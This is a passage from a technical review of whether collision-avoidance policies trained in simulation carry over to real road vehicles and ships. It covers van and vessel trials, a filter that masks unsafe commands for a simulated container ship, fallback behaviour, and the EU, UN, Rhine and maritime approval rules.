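where L is the distance between the axles. For a turn with a radius of 20 m, the van (L = 3.67 m) needs 10.4° and a car with L = 2.7 m needs 7.7°. The policy's output is the same for both vehicles. Measuring the van and tuning its controller took about 30 minutes.

**Observations.** A ready-made network labels the road in images from one forward camera, a detector finds the vehicles, and a program projects both onto a flat surface to make a map in the simulator's format. Distant objects are hard to place because the program assumes the road is flat. The camera is 1.7 m above the road, so a point 20 m ahead appears 4.9° below the horizon. If the van pitches by 1°, the program can place that point 25 m away. The same movement shifts a point 10 m ahead by only about 1 m.

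Huang and colleagues made the two changes one at a time. They trained the policy for one million steps with perfect maps and the new commands, then for 500,000 steps with maps made from simulated camera images. The table gives the results for DriveVLM-RL on the CARLA map used in training:

| Version | Map | Commands | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Perfect | Steering and throttle | 57% |
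| After the first stage | Perfect | Curvature and speed | 37% |
| After the second stage | From the camera | Curvature and speed | 27% |
| Original policy without further training | From the camera | Steering and throttle | 20% |

Only the version after the second stage can run on the van. It completed eight of 30 routes (27%), compared with six (20%) without adaptation, a difference that could easily be chance. Of its 22 failures, 13 were red-light violations and nine were collisions. In four other simulated towns, both the original and the adapted policy completed at most 10% of their routes.

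The camera-based map was poor. On a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the true map was 0.35 for road area and below 0.01 for vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. Huang and colleagues attribute the policy's tolerance of this map to extra training on such maps, whose errors are at least consistent from one image to the next.

The road trials took place on 23 December 2025 on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, with a safety driver in the van and a speed limit of 15 km/h. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of three isolated tasks:

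| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car that varies its speed | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Getting past a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened four times with DriveVLM-RL and 16 times with VLM-RL. The only other failures were one attempt with DriveVLM-RL and two with VLM-RL, in which the van stayed safe but did not finish in time.

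These success rates are much higher than the 27% in simulation because the real-world tasks were much easier. The simulated routes were 3 km long, with dense traffic and traffic lights. The researchers didn't simulate the three Madison tasks, so the van's sim-to-real gap is unknown.

It is also unclear what made the van stop for pedestrians. When Huang and colleagues ran recorded images from the stop-sign street through DriveVLM-RL, its average desired speed fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h when the hazard detector was active. Both figures are about twice the van's speed limit, so this change alone would not have slowed it, though the researchers caution that such a replay only approximates real driving. The van also had a hand-written safety layer that braked for obstacles within a set radius. VLM-RL used the same layer and did far worse, so the layer can't explain the whole result, but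 the successes are due to the policy and the layer together.

The low speed also hid two weaknesses of the map, which covers only about 20 m ahead and becomes less accurate with distance. Braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle stops in 1.2 m from 15 km/h but needs 45 m from 90 km/h.

### Traffic that the trials left out

Sorted by task, the trials show that learned steering transfers well, while the evidence for collision avoidance is thin:

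| Trial | What worked | Other traffic | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and colleagues, 2026 | Steering to a point in wind and with uneven loads | None | Obstacles of any kind |
| NYK | Choosing courses for an autopilot | Ships in Osaka Bay | No results published on particular types of encounter |
| Cui and colleagues | Reaching a goal past virtual obstacles | Ordinary ships, detected by AIS | Real banks, traffic rules |
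| Huang and colleagues | Three separate tasks at low speed, with failures in each | One car, a stationary obstacle or a pedestrian | Busy junctions, lane changes, normal road speeds |

None of these trials tested negotiation, where two parties each adjust to what the other is doing. The leading car in Madison had no reason to respond to the van behind it, and a parked car cannot respond. At sea, other crews may well have changed course for the unmanned vessel, which would have made the policy look better than it was. Checking this would require knowing which vessel turned first and whether the policy's own course would have been safe if the other crew had done nothing.

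These trials are too small to assess rare events. Even 20 attempts without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at the stop sign, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 51% and 91%. The Tartu group plans to drive a self-play policy in the city, which would add tests in ordinary traffic, but encountering many emergencies would take a very long time.

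### Working vessels and commercial systems

No one appears to have published a trial of a learned avoidance policy on a working inland vessel. Some inland vessels sail autonomously in ordinary traffic, but the evidence does not show that they use reinforcement learning to avoid collisions.

The largest recent example is the Letitia, a 135 m container vessel that The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* describes as typical of the fleet serving Rotterdam. In a 2026 demonstration, it sailed between terminals in the port alongside regular traffic. According to Port Technology's *Port of Rotterdam tests autonomous inland vessel MS Letitia*, onboard systems detected other vessels and took avoiding action where necessary, while the skipper kept ultimate responsibility. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Vessel Operations Tested on Belgium's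 Inland Waterways* reports that the 50 m barge Zulu 4 completed a circuit of about 16 km on Belgian waterways, docking and navigating automatically with a safety crew on board.

Claims about artificial intelligence in such projects need care because the learned part may not be what chooses the manoeuvres. According to Euronews (2019), the Dutch company Captain AI used deep learning and a simulator built for training captains, and demonstrated a self-driving water taxi in Rotterdam in late 2017. Deep learning can also be used to recognise boats in camera images, so that demonstration can't be counted as a trial of learned avoidance. A Japanese project with the training ship Shioji Maru combined rule-based software with deep reinforcement learning. In Tokyo Bay, the system suggested avoidance routes in real time, according to Cyprus Shipping News. Suggesting a route is easier than steering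 the ship, because the crew can ignore a suggestion.

The crash records of driverless taxi services reflect the combined performance of sensors, maps, hand-written rules, remote staff and learned components, so they can't be attributed to a policy trained in simulation.

Trials of whole systems can collect many encounters. The Suzaku, a Japanese coastal container ship of 749 gross tons with technology from Orca AI, sailed autonomously for 99% of a 40-hour voyage that began in Tokyo Bay. Marine Link reports 107 automatic avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg alone. If all went well, they would rule out a failure rate above 2.8% per manoeuvre in similar traffic, a far tighter limit than any trial of learned avoidance can support.

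## Safeguards and approval before deployment

The van in Madison carried a safety driver, and the unmanned vessel in the *Sim2Sea* trial carried an operator who could take control at any time. Without such a person on board, other safeguards must correct the policy's mistakes, because a collision penalty in training makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out. Engineers can put a filter between the policy and the controls, add a fallback that brings the vehicle to a safe state when a part fails, and connect the vehicle to a remote operator. An authority must also accept the evidence that these safeguards work before the vehicle may enter ordinary traffic.

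### A filter for encounters at sea

A filter checks commands before the vehicle carries them out. It can replace a dangerous command with a safe one, shift it to the nearest safe one, or strike dangerous commands off the list before the policy chooses. Researchers call the last method action masking. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, applied it to a simulated container ship 175 m long that meets one other vessel. The policy has about 50 commands, nearly all of them combinations of an acceleration and a turning rate. Before each choice, the program works through these steps:

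1. It calculates every position that the other vessel could reach within three minutes. If the agent could hit the vessel there by holding its speed and course, the program declares an emergency, and a hand-written controller takes over.
2. Otherwise, it checks whether the two vessels would collide within seven minutes if both kept their speed and course. If not, the policy may choose any ordinary command.
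3. If they would collide and the agent has priority, the only permitted command is to hold speed and course.
4. If the agent must give way, the program looks for manoeuvres that begin with a turn of at least 20° within 40 seconds, to starboard in head-on and crossing encounters. It simulates each one for up to 200 seconds and keeps those that stay clear of the other vessel and end the risk of collision.

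The policy then chooses among the remaining commands. If m(a) is 1 for a permitted command and 0 for any other, the policy's probabilities become

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) · m(a) / Σ π(a′ | s) · m(a′)

Suppose the agent sails north at 6 m/s, and another vessel approaches from its starboard side at the same speed. Both are 2,400 m from the point where their courses cross, so they would collide in 400 seconds, and the agent must give way. Two of the ordinary turning rates are fast enough. They turn the ship about 28° and 41° to starboard in 40 seconds. If the agent then holds its new course, it passes about 760 m or 1,130 m behind the other vessel, respectively. The policy can choose either turn, but it cannot turn to port or wait.

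In an emergency, the hand-written controller normally steers the ship behind the other vessel. If the other vessel is coming roughly head-on, the controller first turns the ship 90°. If the other vessel is approaching from almost directly astern, the controller speeds up, provided this is certain to resolve the emergency.

### What the guarantee assumes about other traffic

Krasowski and Althoff proved that the permitted commands always comply with their formal version of the collision regulations. The proof covers two power-driven vessels on the open sea without fixed obstacles, and assumes the agent knows the other vessel's position and speed exactly. It doesn't rule out collisions. The regulations require a crew to act in an emergency but don't define the manoeuvre with the least risk, so they could not verify their emergency controller against a standard.

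The proof also assumes that the agent's own ship always moves in the direction it points, without sliding sideways in a turn. The heading filter in the *Sim2Sea* trial failed because of a similar simplification.

Steps 2 and 4 use a constant-velocity forecast for the other vessel. In crossing and overtaking encounters, this matches the law, which first requires the vessel with priority to keep its course and speed. In a head-on encounter the forecast is cautious, since the other vessel should also turn to starboard. The forecast fails if the other crew breaks the rules or follows a bend. Tran and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic because other crews may notice the danger and change course. They consider the problem more serious in confined waterways, where a small forecasting error can lead to a collision.

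The emergency check avoids this assumption by using a worst-case forecast. It treats the other vessel as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to a = 0.045 m/s² and reach at most 10 m/s. As long as the speed limit plays no role, the vessel can reach any point in a disc that moves with its present velocity and has the radius

r(t) = ½ · a · t²

The radius is 81 m after one minute, 324 m after two and 729 m after three, before adding the size of the hulls. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the forecast's limits on speed and acceleration must be wide enough to cover the behaviour of real vessels.

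Such limits work on the open sea, but on a river they would trigger an emergency in every ordinary meeting. Suppose a barge at 3 m/s meets another at 1.8 m/s on a parallel track 200 m away. With the settings above, the program would declare an emergency when the barges were still almost 1.6 km apart, although both were keeping to their own side.

Shortening the forecast to 90 seconds would remove the false alarm, because the other barge could then move at most 182 m sideways. But a loaded barge may need longer than 90 seconds to get out of the way. The forecast has to cover the agent's own manoeuvre without being so long that the other vessel's possible positions fill the river.

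Engineers could narrow the forecast by using AIS data to measure how sharply vessels actually turn on a given stretch. Vessels could also exchange their planned routes, but Tran and colleagues describe the protocol for this as an open problem. Inland vessels often meet several others at once, but Krasowski and Althoff's method handles only one. They argue that only a change to the collision regulations can resolve the conflicting duties that arise among three vessels.

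### What the filter costs

Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of agents, ten of each, for three million steps. The first kind had only a collision penalty, the second also had a penalty based on the traffic rules, and the third had both penalties and the filter. They tested the agents on 600 generated encounters and also added the filter to the first two kinds after training.

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per trip | Time under emergency control |
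|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Collision penalty, filter added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule penalty | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Rule penalty, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Trained with the filter | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

The rule penalty alone reduced violations only slightly. The filter eliminated them, and an agent trained with the filter reached its goal about as often as the agent with only a collision penalty. Its trips averaged 647 seconds, compared with 544 for the agent with the rule penalty.

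Adding the filter after training nearly halved the share of trips that reached the goal, probably because the filter steers the ship into situations that rarely or never occurred in training. Engineers who plan to deploy a policy with a filter should therefore train it with the same filter.

The filter reduced the share of trips that reached their goal by much less in 49 encounters taken from a month of AIS data off the coast of the United States. Agents without the filter reached their goals in 83 to 85% of trips, compared with 78 to 82% for agents with it, regardless of when it was added. These encounters were less dangerous, and each kind of agent without a filter collided in only two of 490 runs (0.41%).

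The generated traffic barely tested the filter's assumptions, because the other vessel kept nearly the same speed and course throughout, with a random change of at most 2.9° to its initial heading. Even in traffic like this, 600 encounters without a collision only rule out a collision rate above about 0.5%. A harder test would include vessels that turn towards the agent halfway through its evasive manoeuvre.

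### When the system has to give up

The fallback for a car is usually to stop. The term for this in the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), is a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle must perform it after a failure that prevents it from driving, or when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure, and stop in the safest possible place. At 4 m/s², a car needs 24 m to stop from 50 km/h and 78 m from 90 km/h.

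Stopping is a less simple fallback for a barge than for a car. If a stopped barge's engine fails, a current of 1.5 m/s carries it 90 m every minute. A barge that holds its position in the fairway also blocks other traffic. A safe fallback on a river would often mean continuing slowly to an anchorage or berth, which requires working steering, propulsion and collision avoidance. These systems need backups that don't fail along with the learned policy.

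Remote operators also have different roles on roads and on water. Under the 2022 EU regulation, a remote operator may never drive the vehicle, but may ask it to stop safely or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. After a safe stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h.

In Flanders, by contrast, staff in remote operations centres steer inland and seagoing ships, with a crew on board as backup (Eloot, Cisneros and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation and Application of Model-Based and Model-Free Track Controllers for Ship Manoeuvring*). Remote operation is more practical on water because vessels move more slowly. In each second an operator takes to understand a situation, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m, while a barge at 3 m/s travels 3 m. Even so, two barges 900 m apart that close at 4.8 m/s meet in about three minutes. An operator who needs one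 minute to understand the situation has about two left to manoeuvre a vessel that turns slowly.

### Approval for the road

Authorities in Europe must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. A 2022 EU regulation covers automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking in designated car parks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. For automated parking, the amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles may receive approval, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

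Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer must state the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as area, road type, weather and time of day. Within these conditions, the vehicle must follow the country's traffic rules and handle three kinds of scenario: ordinary traffic, critical situations such as a sudden obstacle, and failures of its own parts. It must also anticipate pedestrians and cyclists who are hidden from view. Training with complete object lists does not teach a policy to do this, because the lists include every road user.

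The vehicle must not expose people to more risk than a manually driven one would in comparable service. The manufacturer sets the criteria for this, using accident data and the performance of careful drivers where such data exist. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, twice the crash-free distance is needed to show that the vehicle matches them rather than the average driver.

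This regulation's definition of time-to-collision also assumes constant speed, so a safety margin based on it can be too short behind a braking car.

Worldwide rules are close behind. In June 2026, as UN News (2026) reported, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted common requirements for automated driving. They take two legal forms, because some countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals, while others, such as the United States, use different systems:

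- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains, each country has to take it into national law and may adopt only parts of it.

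The January 2026 draft required a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Under the global version, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. They also need an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the rules rely more on these procedures, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks.

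A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For a vessel with a filter like Krasowski and Althoff's, one claim would be that the filter allows only commands that avoid a collision. This claim depends on three others: that the sensors detect every vessel, that no vessel accelerates beyond the assumed limit, and that the hull responds as the model predicts. AIS data could support the claim about acceleration, and turning trials the claim about the hull. A reviewer can examine the weakest claim directly, which is not possible with only a collision rate from a simulator.

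### Approval on the Rhine and at sea

The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine classifies automation by who does what. Eloot and colleagues summarise its 2022 levels:

| Level | What the system does | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers | Boatmaster |
| 2 | Steers and controls propulsion | Boatmaster |
| 3 | Also avoids collisions, under set conditions | Boatmaster, on request |
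| 4 | As level 3 | The system |
| 5 | Navigates without set conditions | The system |

The learned rudder policy that Waltz and colleagues tested would be level 1 on its own. Combined with their planning policy, it would also avoid collisions, which corresponds to level 3 if a boatmaster stands by. The level describes the division of work, not how well the system performs. According to Eloot and colleagues, research on levels 1 to 3 was under way in 2025, but research on levels 4 and 5 had not begun.

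The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine reviews trials that depart from the Rhine regulations, for instance on the minimum crew, as pilot projects and can allow exceptions for a limited time. These exceptions are much narrower than a type approval, which covers every vehicle of the same design.

The International Maritime Organization is developing a code for autonomous seagoing cargo ships. Under the timetable its safety committee agreed in 2025, a voluntary code was due in May 2026. A mandatory one is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. The collision regulations continue to apply to autonomous ships, so the code alone will not settle which duty comes first when three vessels meet.

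### What authorities require and what papers provide

Research papers answer scientific questions and aren't applications for approval, so gaps are to be expected. The road requirements provide the most detailed yardstick:

| Requirement | Usual evidence in research on learned avoidance |
|---|---|
| Stated operating conditions, and a vehicle that detects when it leaves them | The simulator's settings; the policy cannot detect that it has left them |
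| Compliance with all local traffic rules | A few rules, often without a rate of violations |
| Ordinary, critical and failure scenarios | Staged or generated encounters; few failures beyond sensor noise |
| A simulation whose credibility the manufacturer has assessed | Training and testing often in the same simulator |
| Track tests and tests in real traffic | None, or a few dozen runs at low speed |
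| Risk no higher than with human drivers | Comparison with other algorithms |
| A fallback after failures | Usually none |
| Safety management and monitoring in service | None |

*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) is typical in scope. Heiberg and colleagues trained a policy to follow Rules 14 to 16 of the collision regulations, using a reward based on collision risk, and tested it in staged encounters and simulations based on AIS data. They simulated a 1:70 model of a supply ship in water without wind, waves or current. They set aside Rules 6 and 8, on safe speed and on how to avoid collisions, as particularly hard to quantify, but an authority that requires compliance with the law cannot leave them out.

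Testing a policy in a second simulator and with a weakened thruster, as in Batista and colleagues' boat tests, would be a fairly easy way to supply some of the missing evidence. For inland vessels, Eloot and colleagues describe software that lets outside developers connect their controllers to the ship simulators at Flanders Hydraulics, a Belgian research institute. These simulators include the pull of banks and passing ships, so developers could test how a policy trained without these forces handles them before it steers a real vessel.

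Researchers often report average results over ten networks trained from different random starting points, to show that a method works reliably. But an authority approves the one network that the manufacturer installs, and the average is little help in judging whether that network has a rare fault.

Under the UN rules, a system also cannot depend on learning that modifies it while it drives, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers may still retrain a network and install the new version, but under the EU regulation they must identify the software relevant to the approval and control its updates. The regular retraining that Hart and colleagues propose for their vessel forecaster would be an update of this kind. If the makers of a similar system sought approval, they would have to show after each retraining that the forecaster had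 not become worse in situations it previously handled safely.
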